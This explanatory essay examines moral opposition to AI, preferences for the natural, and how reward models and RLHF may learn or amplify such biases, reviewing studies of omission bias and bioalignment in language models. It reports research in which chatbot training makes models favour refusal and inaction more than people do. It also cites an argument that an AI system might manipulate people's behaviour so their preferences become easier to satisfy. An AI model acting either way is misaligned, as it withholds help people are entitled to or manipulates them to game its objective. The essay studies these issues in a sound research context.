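Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues then invited participants from two of the surveys back for a grading task in which they could use AI, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after the other. People who had moralized AI more in the survey used it less, even though it would have benefited them. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization, roughly the gap between an average person and someone stricter than five people in six, used AI 42 percent less.

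This is better evidence of commitment than a questionnaire answer, because people gave something up, and did so long after the survey. It does not show that they were indifferent to consequences. The benefit went to the participant, while many complaints about AI concern harm to others, such as artists or workers who lose their income. Someone who refuses a personal advantage because they believe it would harm others is weighing consequences. Participants might also have avoided the AI because they expected it to grade badly.

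The researchers also found that a single underlying factor best described people's attitudes to the different uses. People who condemned AI art more than average tended to condemn AI companions and legal tools more than average too. The researchers interpret this as a general moral sentiment about AI rather than a set of separate judgments about the risks and benefits of each use.

This is compatible with the survey of 100 items, in which average acceptability ranged from 1.31, for letting AI decide on launching nuclear weapons, to 6.01, for thanking an assistant. People can differ in how harshly they judge AI overall and still agree on which uses are worse. For example, one person may be harsher than another about everything to do with AI, but both may consider a robot lover worse than a robot accountant.

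It is less certain what the general attitude consists of. Moral conviction would produce a single factor, but so would distrust of technology companies or fear of losing control, since either would affect opinions of every use. According to the abstract of the earlier version, moral attitudes come first and shape the reasons people later give, but a statistical model of answers given at one time cannot establish that order.

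### The reasons opponents give

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues report that people who moralized AI typically justified their opposition in pragmatic language. If an aversion to the unnatural lay behind this opposition, one might expect opponents to mention it. The researchers do not report in their summary how many people objected that AI is unnatural or that its makers are playing God, so it is unclear from the summary whether such objections are as rare as they were in the European survey on synthetic cells.

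Other research also finds mainly practical worries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys, names job losses, privacy violations and loss of control as the chief concerns. In one international survey, 53 percent of respondents expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. KSL's *BYU study examines why people are reluctant to use artificial intelligence* lists distrust of the results, doubts about ethics and the lack of a human touch as reasons.

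The missing human touch is the objection closest to a concern about naturalness. The review also mentions Japanese respondents who opposed AI in child-rearing and personal care because they thought it morally important that humans do this work. In the survey of 100 items, 78 percent of American participants called an AI robot that looks after children unnatural, and 86 percent called it risky. People may object to the same thing in each case and call it unnatural only when a questionnaire includes the word.

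Inzlicht draws a bolder conclusion in the announcement of a talk, Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026). He argues that practical worries cannot explain why people resist AI across such different uses and after seeing that it works. He thinks a meaningful share of the opposition comes from a conviction that using AI is simply wrong.

He may be right about some opponents. But a single practical worry, such as privacy, can apply to many uses, and a person with three reasons for opposing something can reasonably keep opposing it after someone rebuts the first. To tell a sincere reason from a rationalization, an experimenter would have to convincingly remove all of a person's stated worries at once and then ask again. Any opposition that remained might still rest on fairness to artists or respect for human work rather than on beliefs about nature or God.

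### Creation and idolatry

Religious authorities have been more explicit about God. In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence. It begins from the belief that intelligence is a gift and part of how God made humans in his image.

The Vatican does not treat an attempt to build a second intelligence as an offence against that belief. Aleteia's *Vatican offices release note on AI* (2025) quotes the passage in which the Church encourages science and technology because it sees them as a "collaboration of man and woman with God" that helps to perfect the world. On this view, making things can be a way of serving God, as it can for the Lutherans whom Waytz and Young mention.

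The note's religious objection is to idolatry. The Vatican observes that as societies lose touch with the transcendent, some people are tempted to look to AI for meaning or fulfilment, which it believes only God can truly provide. A writer on Missio Dei, a Catholic website, quotes the conclusion that people who do this end up worshipping "not AI" but "humanity itself", which becomes enslaved to its own work, and considers this perhaps the note's most important lesson.

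Here a person gives God's role to a machine, whereas the usual complaint about playing God is that a scientist takes over that role. The fault lies with whoever turns to the machine for salvation, whether or not they helped build it. A user could make an idol of a simple chatbot, even though people might never be tempted to worship a far more intelligent system that designs medicines.

The Vatican's argument therefore does not imply a general ban on making intelligent machines. The Vatican asks people to evaluate individual applications in context, according to whether they promote human dignity, the human vocation and the common good. It adds that a technology's effects may not be predictable at the start, and that everyone from individual users to governments should respond as these become clearer. Much of this is a judgment about consequences, which new evidence could change. Evidence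 that a machine worked perfectly would not answer the objection to idolatry, because such a machine might be even more tempting as a substitute for God.

Many Americans seem to share some of the unease. In the survey of 100 items, 73 percent called it unnatural to rely on AI for spiritual guidance, although only 33 percent called it risky. But Zheng and colleagues found that people who were more religious sought moral advice from chatbots more often. The Vatican's warning would cover this habit only if they began to treat the answers as a replacement for faith.

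## What a model trained on human judgments would learn

The equations that Eriksson and colleagues fitted to their survey are simple learned value models. Chatbot developers train much larger ones, using neural networks instead of short equations. Few studies have looked for a naturalness preference in these larger models, so the reasons to expect one come mainly from how developers train them and from evidence about other features, such as answer length.

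### From human judgments to a score

Developers can train a model on ratings or on comparisons. Training on ratings adjusts the model until its predictions are as close as possible to people's ratings. Suppose that people rate artificial products half a point lower on average than equally good natural ones, and that individual ratings also vary at random by about 1.5 points. Averaging 100 ratings reduces the random variation to about 0.15 points, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to about 0.015. The half-point penalty stays the same, so collecting more ratings only measures it more precisely.

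With comparisons, people see two options and choose one. Chatbot developers often use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to give each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual rule for fitting the scores, called the Bradley-Terry model, is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

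Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. If people choose A and B equally often, the two scores are equal. If 60 percent choose A, its score is about 0.41 higher than B's.

A small group with a consistent preference can produce a gap of this size. For example, raters might compare pairs of medicines that differ only in that one is natural. If a fifth of the raters always choose the natural medicine and the others don't care and choose at random, the natural medicine wins 60 percent of the time, because it gets the 20 percent who prefer it and half of the other 80 percent. A system that always recommends the option with the highest score would recommend the natural medicine to everyone.

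If as many raters consistently favoured the artificial medicine as the natural one, their judgments would cancel out. The model would learn no preference between the medicines, even though some people on each side felt strongly.

Raters' errors cancel out only if they point in different directions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that any influence that shifts many raters' judgments the same way can bias the learned score, even when the raters work independently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in two sets of training data that inconsistent answers can also lean in one direction. For 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful.

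Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people often answer questions without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot from the wording. This is especially likely with technologies that few people have thought about. If most descriptions of a new machine mention synthetic filters and few compare it to a leaf, a model could learn an aversion to the machine that came largely from those descriptions.

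### A worked example

The published equation for personal uses of AI is

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

Each quality is measured as the share of people who say the use has it. If 30 percent of people call a hypothetical service risky, 60 percent call it beneficial, 10 percent call it dishonest and 20 percent think it reduces accountability, its score is 5.08 before unnaturalness is included.

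If 20 percent of people call the service unnatural, the equation subtracts 0.32 and predicts an acceptability of about 4.76. If 80 percent do, it subtracts 1.27 and predicts about 3.81. The neutral point on the scale is 4, so the predicted rating falls from slightly acceptable to slightly unacceptable even though people's views of the risks and benefits stay the same. To make up the difference, the share of people who see a benefit would have to rise from 60 to 95 percent. Removing all perceived risk would add only 0.31 points.

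The equation works well for a real use with fairly similar figures, relying on AI for emotional support in a crisis. It predicts a rating of 4.21, and people's average rating was 4.25. But Eriksson and colleagues included that use among the 40 they fitted the equation to, so the close match doesn't test how well the equation predicts ratings of new uses.

The calculation illustrates how unnaturalness can predict disapproval, but it does not prove that unnaturalness causes it. This difference is unimportant for forecasting survey results, but it matters when a system acts on the scores. The system might raise the predicted score by describing the service in more natural terms without changing what people objected to.

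### How training can exaggerate a preference

A reward model may also rely on a feature more heavily than people do. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites research showing that people chose the longer of two answers in 56 to 63 percent of pairs in public datasets. Although this imbalance was mild, reward models trained on such data produced scores that correlated strongly with length.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this kind of exaggeration by rewriting answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one at a time. On average, having more of one of these features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices but at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

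In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. But when the researchers compared answers that differed mainly in jargon, the reward models disagreed with most human raters in more than half the cases. The models disagreed with people much less about lists, where their choices were fairly close to people's.

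The word "natural" is also easy to detect and often appears beside things people like, so a model might use it as a shortcut in the same way. This is a prediction by analogy, since neither study examined naturalness.

The human judgments may not be the only source of the preference. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models trained on identical human judgments but built from different language models, Llama and Gemma. The reward models kept some of the differences in values between the two language models. A reward model could therefore already associate "unnatural" with "bad" from ordinary text before it is trained on any ratings of technologies.

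Developers can reduce such effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as the worse one, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. *Patterning in Practice* describes a method that reweights the existing data and requires no new comparisons.

A developer could similarly add pairs of identical medicines, one labelled natural and the other synthetic, and mark each pair as a tie. But the developer would first have to decide that the label should not matter, and far more people would defend a preference for natural things than would defend long-winded answers for their own sake.

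### Danger or unnaturalness

Suppose that in all the training data, the more unnatural a technology is, the more dangerous it is. One model subtracts points for danger, and uses unnaturalness only as a proxy when it has no better information. Another subtracts points for unnaturalness itself. With invented scores from 0 to 1 for each quality, the models might be

Danger model: acceptability = 6 − 3 × danger

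Unnaturalness model: acceptability = 6 − 3 × unnaturalness

| Technology | Danger | Unnaturalness | Danger model | Unnaturalness model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal tea | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| New food additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Untested gene treatment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Synthetic blood, shown to be safe | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 3.3 |

The first three technologies are in the training data, and both models predict people's judgments of them perfectly, as would any mixture of the two. The two models' predictions differ only for the synthetic blood, and a million more examples like the first three would not show which prediction is right.

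The developers need examples that are more dangerous than unnatural, or the reverse. The survey of AI uses contains some, since people called managing personal finances risky but not unnatural, and found romance with a robot much more unnatural than risky. The equation's penalty for unnaturalness therefore captures more than perceived risk, but it could still reflect a concern the survey did not measure, such as loneliness or dependence.

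The developers could also ask people about the synthetic blood. If most people reject it even though they fully accept that it is safe, the unnaturalness model predicts better. It would still be unclear whether they are expressing a value or making a mistake.

### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

Even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation does not reveal what they want, according to a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which includes any biases and turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

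For any reward function at all, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour observed. A patient who refuses synthetic blood might be explained in at least four ways:

- The patient values natural blood and chooses accordingly.
- The patient cares only about health, but a bias gets in the way.
- The patient wants nothing and follows fixed habits.
- The patient longs for synthetic blood and always does the opposite of what they want.

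The last two explanations are absurd, but they predict the refusal as well as the others do. One might hope to exclude them by preferring simple explanations, the principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, reversing both components costs almost nothing. If −p is a planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then

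(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A person who pursues their goals behaves identically to a person who has the opposite goals and consistently works against them, and a program that describes one needs only a few extra symbols to describe the other.

In physics, it makes no practical difference which of two theories someone uses if both always make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* argues that with theories about a person's preferences, it can make a difference. A doctor who thinks the patient values natural blood should respect the refusal, but one who thinks the refusal comes from a bias might try to talk the patient out of it.

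One objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. A "law" that lists everything that ever happens would fit all the data, yet scientists do well by preferring simple theories. A sensible account of human motives can also be complicated and still be the simplest explanation of human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, but they offer this as a conjecture.

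The objection may show that Occam's razor can rule out the absurd explanations. It does not help much with naturalness, because the two serious explanations are that people value naturalness and that they are biased toward it. Both are sensible, and neither is obviously simpler.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that developers have to build some of them in because observation alone cannot supply them.

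### What extra assumptions can achieve

Researchers can sometimes recover people's preferences from imperfect choices. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) concerns people who repeatedly make a yes-or-no decision without knowing all the facts. It gives conditions under which an observer can work out exactly how such a person weighs wrongly saying yes against wrongly saying no, even if the person does not decide optimally.

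A bias can even help an observer infer what a person wants, but only if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole regardless of what they want, so the observer learns nothing about their preferences. An over-optimistic person risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell what they want.

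Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from data. They simulated agents moving around a grid where some squares carried rewards and others penalties. Some agents were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and others had different faults or none. A neural network had to infer how each agent planned and which rewards it was pursuing. They then measured how much of the available reward someone would collect by acting on the inferred rewards.

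| What the researchers assumed | Share of available reward, average |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| The agent plans well, with random errors | 79.7% |
| The agent's wants are known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| The agent plans roughly well, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| Nothing about how well the agent plans | 2.6% |

Learning the agents' biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with some help. Without an assumption about how well the agents planned, the method recovered almost nothing of what they wanted, but this version was the best at predicting their next moves. For the agent without faults, it predicted 72.4 percent of moves correctly, compared with 63.6 percent for the version that started from good planning.

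So a learned value model could predict human verdicts on new technologies very accurately and still be badly wrong about what people value. Shah and colleagues could check the answers because the agents were simulated and the tasks simple, but nobody can look up a real person's true reward function.

Developers can instead specify a bias in advance. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for false beliefs and temptation. They give the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model that assumes people choose what they value, apart from random errors, would infer that this person values smoking.

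Their own test used a person choosing where to eat. In two of three episodes the person ended up at a donut shop, and in the third they reached a vegetarian cafe by a longer route that didn't pass a donut shop. A standard model infers a preference for donuts, because the person chose them more often. Evans and colleagues' model allowed for the temptation of immediate rewards and gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. The detour matters because someone who simply liked donuts would have no reason to avoid the shop.

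Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 percent also thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error is 7 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that most people would agree with the model.

The same approach could help with naturalness. A shopper who asks a friend to hide the labels on two identical vitamins is like the person who takes the detour. A model that allowed for a bias against synthetic products could treat the request as evidence that the shopper does not endorse that bias. False beliefs matter too, since someone may reject a modified crop only because they think it causes cancer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) mentions a method by Gong and Zhang for jointly inferring what people want and how they believe the world works.

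However, Evans and colleagues decided beforehand that giving in to temptation could go against what a person wants, and many people who give in would agree. Treating aversion to the unnatural as a bias is a more controversial decision, and people who sincerely value nature would reject it.

### When every option is artificial

The effect of a naturalness preference on proposals to use AI depends on how the model measures naturalness. If the model uses people's ratings, as the survey did, it can rank a robot lover below a robot accountant. If it defines "unnatural" as "made by humans", every AI proposal gets the maximum unnaturalness score of 1.

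The penalty is then the same for all of them and cannot affect how they rank against each other. It matters only when the model compares them with something natural or with doing nothing. Suppose that, before any penalty, a model gives 5.0 to one AI system for detecting cancer, 4.5 to another, and 4.0 to leaving things as they are. Subtracting 1.59 from both AI systems gives:

| Option | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
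|---|---|---|
| First AI system | 5.0 | 3.41 |
| Second AI system | 4.5 | 2.91 |
| No new system | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The first system still ranks above the second, but doing nothing now ranks above both. Developers who tested only whether the model ranked AI systems sensibly would miss this. If unnaturalness is a proxy for danger, it is also a poor one here, because the penalty doesn't indicate which system is more dangerous.

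The 1.59 figure comes from a survey that covered only AI, so it may not be the right penalty for comparing AI with a human doctor or with inaction. A developer would need judgments of all these options on the same scale. Even then, calling inaction "natural" is questionable when it means leaving patients with the existing scanners and computers.

### Judgments with a date

People's judgments can change after a model has learned them. A model trained on Americans' 1969 opinions of IVF would probably still give disapproving answers about it today unless somebody retrained it. Eriksson and colleagues likewise call their findings on AI a snapshot.

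The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists changes in raters' labels over time among the common sources of error and recommends regular audits. Such a change may be an error when the question is factual, but on a moral question it may mean that people have changed their minds for good reasons. An audit designed to keep labels constant would then preserve the old view.

A model could also help an old objection persist. In the survey, the uses of AI that people had more experience with were also more acceptable to them, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.73. Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which acceptable uses spread and the resulting experience makes them more acceptable. If a company used a learned value model to reject unfamiliar proposals, people would never gain the experience that might change their minds.

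The latest opinion isn't necessarily the best one. People can get used to things they were right to oppose, and companies can make a product hard to avoid. Developers could record when each judgment was made and ask the same questions again every few years. If the answers changed, they could investigate whether people had learned something, such as that a treatment was safe, or had merely stopped noticing it.

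### Keeping a bias or deleting a value

If a model keeps a naturalness preference that is really a bias, it will score safe and useful technologies too low. Patients may go without a treatment that would have helped them, and nobody may notice, because people who never received it cannot report its benefits. If developers delete a preference that reflects a real value, the model will rate as acceptable things that people have reason to reject. The developers may not notice these errors either, since they will have removed the part of the model that would have flagged them. They will also have removed a possible warning about dangers that tests have missed.

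A developer who is unsure which mistake is more likely can keep both interpretations and average their ratings, weighted by confidence in each. The danger model rated the safe synthetic blood 5.7 and the unnaturalness model rated it 3.3. If each is equally likely to be right, the average is 4.5, slightly above the neutral point of 4. The average falls below 4 only if the developer is more than about 71 percent confident in the unnaturalness model.

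But the average hides the disagreement between the two models, which may be the most useful information they provide. When their scores differ widely, a system could show people both scores and ask them to decide. For a medical treatment, it could report the evidence of safety and let each patient choose, but cooling the planet would affect everyone, so people would have to make that decision together.

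Developers could count the preferences people endorse after reflection rather than their first reactions. This also rests on a normative assumption, but it has the advantage of judging people by their own standards. Of the two shoppers who refuse the synthetic vitamin, developers would count the preference of the one who endorses it and discount the other's.

Reflection does not always produce a stable answer. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle. When the researchers argued for one answer, some participants changed their minds about what they had just called rational. Even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Reflective equilibrium is the best-known method for bringing judgments and principles into line, but Armstrong and Mindermann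 note that philosophers have never agreed on exactly what it requires.

Researchers also disagree about whether people always have a preference for their answers to reveal. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) assumes that people have true preferences, which cognitive biases may hide. Ghafouri and colleagues think that many answers express no preference, and that developers should check for one before combining people's answers. On their view, someone who reflects on synthetic blood for the first time may be forming a preference rather than discovering one, and the arguments they happen to hear will influence it.

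To test how stable an objection is, researchers could first make sure that people understand and accept the description of the technology. This step greatly reduced apparent absolutism about genetically modified food. They could then present arguments on both sides, varying the order between people, and ask again some weeks later. An objection that persisted would deserve more weight than one that depended on which argument came last.

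The developers should not let the system they are training choose the arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI system built to satisfy inferred preferences may score better by changing people's behaviour, if the new behaviour fits preferences that are easier to satisfy. To check for this, researchers could give one group arguments chosen by the system and another group arguments chosen by its critics, and compare the two groups' conclusions.

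## What tests of language models show

Researchers do not seem to have published a direct test of whether language models prefer what is natural or are averse to playing God. They could describe to a model two medicines with the same risks and benefits, one from a plant and one from a laboratory, and ask which it would recommend. They could also ask it to rate new and established medical procedures, as Waytz and Young asked people to do.

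Researchers have tested the moral judgments of AI systems in many other ways, at least since *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, an early system trained on crowd judgments. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a recent comparison of people and models, comes close to the subject. It covers eight kinds of bad argument, including the appeal to nature, such as the claim that cocaine is good for you because it is natural. But a model that recognises this mistake in a stated argument might still make it unprompted, for example by recommending a plant medicine because it is natural.

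Other studies tested how models rate biological engineering's chances of success, whether they favour inaction, and how severely they judge offences against purity. Developers have since released stronger models than any of those tested, so the results describe the versions tested and may not hold for newer ones.

### Biological and synthetic solutions to engineering problems

The closest thing to a direct test is about engineering. In *Bioalignment*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave ten models 50 problems about materials, energy, manufacturing and algorithms. Each problem listed six places to look for a solution, three biological and three synthetic. For a light material stronger than carbon fibre, the biological options were the club of a mantis shrimp, the silk of a bagworm larva and the skeleton of a deep-sea sponge. The synthetic options were computer simulations of atoms, collections of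 synthetic polymers and a database of patents.

For each option, the models estimated several figures used in the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of one's money to bet:

fraction to bet = p − (1 − p) / b

Here p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked. Someone with a 60 percent chance of doubling their stake should bet 20 percent of their money. In the engineering problems, p was the chance that an option would lead to something better than the best existing technology.

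Northen and Wang's score uses only p, a model's estimate of an option's chance of success. The score is the average p for the biological options minus the average p for the synthetic ones, so +0.22 means that the model rated the biological options' chance of success 22 percentage points higher on average.

| Model | Average score | Spread between problems | Northen and Wang's label |
|---|---|---|---|
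| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.224 | 0.055 | Pro-biological |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.164 | 0.166 | Pro-biological |
| Mistral 7B | +0.059 | 0.111 | Pro-biological |
| Llama 8B | −0.031 | 0.064 | Neutral |
| Phi-3 3.8B | −0.038 | 0.143 | Neutral |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.045 | 0.057 | Neutral |
| GPT-4o | −0.053 | 0.074 | Neutral |
| Qwen 3B | −0.111 | 0.069 | Pro-synthetic |
| Llama 3B | −0.141 | 0.112 | Pro-synthetic |
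| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.143 | 0.146 | Pro-synthetic |

Northen and Wang write in their abstract that most of the models were biased in favour of synthetic solutions. Seven of the ten did score below zero, on the synthetic side of the scale, but Northen and Wang labelled only three of them pro-synthetic. By their own cut-off of −0.05, they should also have labelled GPT-4o pro-synthetic.

A model labelled neutral can still lean one way. GPT-5.2's scores varied so little from problem to problem that its average of −0.045 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The positive scores were large, however, so the average across all ten models is only about −0.01. Even two versions of Gemini Flash leaned in opposite directions. The results are better evidence that the models disagreed than that language models in general favour synthetic solutions.

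The scores also depend on how Northen and Wang set up the problems. The biological options were always A, C and E, so a model's tendency to rate earlier or later options higher would affect its score. Claude Opus 4.5 helped to write the problems and then got the highest score, a result Northen and Wang say to interpret with caution. In the carbon fibre problem, the biological options were particular structures, while the synthetic ones were mostly ways of searching through many possibilities. A model might give simulation a better chance for that reason alone.

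Northen and Wang tried to make both sets of options equally plausible, and they took the differences between the models as a sign that they had succeeded. But those differences do not show that the right score is zero. If synthetic approaches succeed more often in some of these fields, a negative score is accurate rather than biased.

Northen and Wang asked the models to predict outcomes, so even a perfectly fair version of this test would not measure moral approval. A person may expect human cloning to work and still think it wrong, or admire a building material grown from fungus but doubt that it will hold up a roof. The test also does not measure a preference for naturalness, because that would require holding the outcomes equal.

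Many of the biological options would not lead to natural products either. A factory that copied the structure of a sponge would make something artificial, and an algorithm modelled on ants still runs on a computer. Rozin's participants judged naturalness largely by how something was processed, so they might have rated a sponge-inspired material as quite unnatural.

*AI-AI Bias* (2024) is also only loosely connected with naturalness. In its experiments, models consistently preferred product descriptions written by language models to those written by people. That preference concerns how a product is described, and it could exist for a herbal tea as well as a plastic chair.

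### Training a model to favour biology

Northen and Wang then tried to raise the scores of the two smallest Llama and Qwen models. They collected 6,636 scientific papers on biological approaches to technical problems and trained the models further on part of this material. Llama's score rose from −0.141 to −0.009 and Qwen's from −0.111 to −0.057. The models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

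Llama needed about 5.5 million tokens, or pieces of words, and Qwen about half a million, which are tiny amounts by the standards of model training. Training on the whole collection raised Llama's score to +0.102 when the material was in the form of questions and answers, but only to −0.008 when it was plain text from the papers.

The experiment shows that a developer can easily change a lean of this kind, at least in small models, but it is less clear what the models learned. An engineer who read hundreds of papers about successful biological designs would probably also think such designs more likely to work, without coming to value nature more. Northen and Wang compared each model with the same model before the extra training, not with a copy trained on unrelated papers, so extra training on any subject could have caused some of the change. Llama's score also fluctuated between −0.052 and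 +0.043 during most of the training, so the exact final figure means little.

Northen and Wang want models to favour biology more strongly, as a safety measure. They reason that an AI system trained to see living things as poorly understood and irreplaceable sources of useful solutions will be less likely to destroy them, even if other safeguards fail. They call this a weak complement to existing methods and acknowledge that it could lead a model to recommend a biological approach where a synthetic one is clearly better. Bioaligned Labs, a non-profit that Northen founded, funded the work.

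Northen and Wang's argument depends on biology remaining useful. A system that protected a rainforest only as a source of engineering ideas would lose its reason to protect it once it had recorded everything it could use. To keep protecting the forest after that, the system would have to value nature for nature's own sake, which the benchmark does not measure. Northen and Wang also say they do not know whether the scores predict what a model would do.

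### Amplified omission bias

Omission bias could also make a model seem to respect nature. This bias is the tendency to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act. Leaving nature alone usually means not acting, so a model with a strong omission bias might advise against cooling the planet with sulphur even if naturalness had no effect on its judgments.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared the moral advice of language models with people's own choices. In the first of four studies, they gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans. The dilemmas included whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models' answers favored inaction more often than people's did,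 whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in problems about cooperation, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action. When it required none, such as staying in a job that one hates but that helps many people, they chose it 99.25 percent of the time on average.

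In the second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The omission bias remained, and most of the models tended to answer "no" whatever the wording. A third study used everyday conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The average gap between "yes" and "no" answers was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

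To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The base model had only been pretrained, which means it had learned to predict the next word in a large amount of text. The other two had received further training, called fine-tuning. One was trained to be a helpful chatbot, and the other, called Centaur, was trained to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

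Centaur had also been fine-tuned, so the comparison suggests that the biases come from chatbot training and not from fine-tuning in general. Maier told Dolan that they came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. If so, this training made the chatbot favour inaction more strongly than people do, much as reward models can exaggerate people's mild preference for longer answers.

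This evidence comes from one family of models, though, and a base model that answered almost at random would also appear unbiased. Cheung and colleagues write in their abstract (reprinted in Lewis 2025, *Normalizing*) only that the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and chance on other cognitive biases. Their title, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, indicates that those biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning then modifies them. A preference for naturalness could come from either stage, and knowing the source of omission bias would not establish which.

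A larger test suggests that omission bias varies greatly in size between models. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. In the first version the friend waits to be asked, and in the second the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both to telling the friend to proceed and to stopping the friend has favoured inaction, even though the deer suffers in the first version and dies quickly in the second.

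Eight models did this in 6.3 to 55.0 percent of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Larger models did it less often than smaller ones from the same family. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it often favoured acting instead, answering "yes" to both questions in 22.7 percent of cases, more than any other model. These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues kept only cases where a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher.

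The same method could distinguish omission bias from a preference for the natural. Suppose a country is already cooling the planet with sulphur and asks a model whether to stop. Omission bias would favour continuing, since that requires no new decision, while a preference for the natural would favour stopping.

### How the form of a question changes the answer

In Lee and colleagues' test, inaction always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" regardless of the question would appear to have an omission bias. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" may be favouring the word "no" or whichever answer is listed second.

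Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities by varying the question, the order of the answers and their labels. Ten models, some tested at several levels of reasoning, judged twenty moral dilemmas in about 1.35 million trials. The largest apparent yes-no biases came almost entirely from the word used as the answer and its position in the list of answers.

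Several of the newest models had a different bias, leaning towards the affirmative verdict even when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no". Other influences hid this bias in a simpler test, in which Huang only reversed the question. Asking the models to reason for longer reduced some of these effects but not others.

Huang's results suggest that much of the yes-no bias Cheung and colleagues found may be a reaction to the format and not a moral stance. Huang did not test the omission bias, so the results do not account for it. They are a reason for caution about Lee and colleagues' figures, which do not separate the two biases.

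Huang also got around the problem by having models explain in their own words what they would do, then having other models classify the explanations. Two families of classifiers agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers and never assigned the same answer to opposite sides. The explanations also matched the models' ratings on a graded scale fairly well.

Oh and Demberg (2025) had already reported, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' responses. Because the presentation of the options can distort such tests, the fixed order of options in Northen and Wang's engineering problems is a serious weakness.

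### Purity compared with human judgments

Studies of moral foundations are more closely related to a preference for naturalness. In moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, moral intuitions fall into a few groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity (or sanctity) and, in later versions, liberty. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) defines purity as covering disgust, contamination and the wish to live in a more natural way, and lists naturalness among the virtues.

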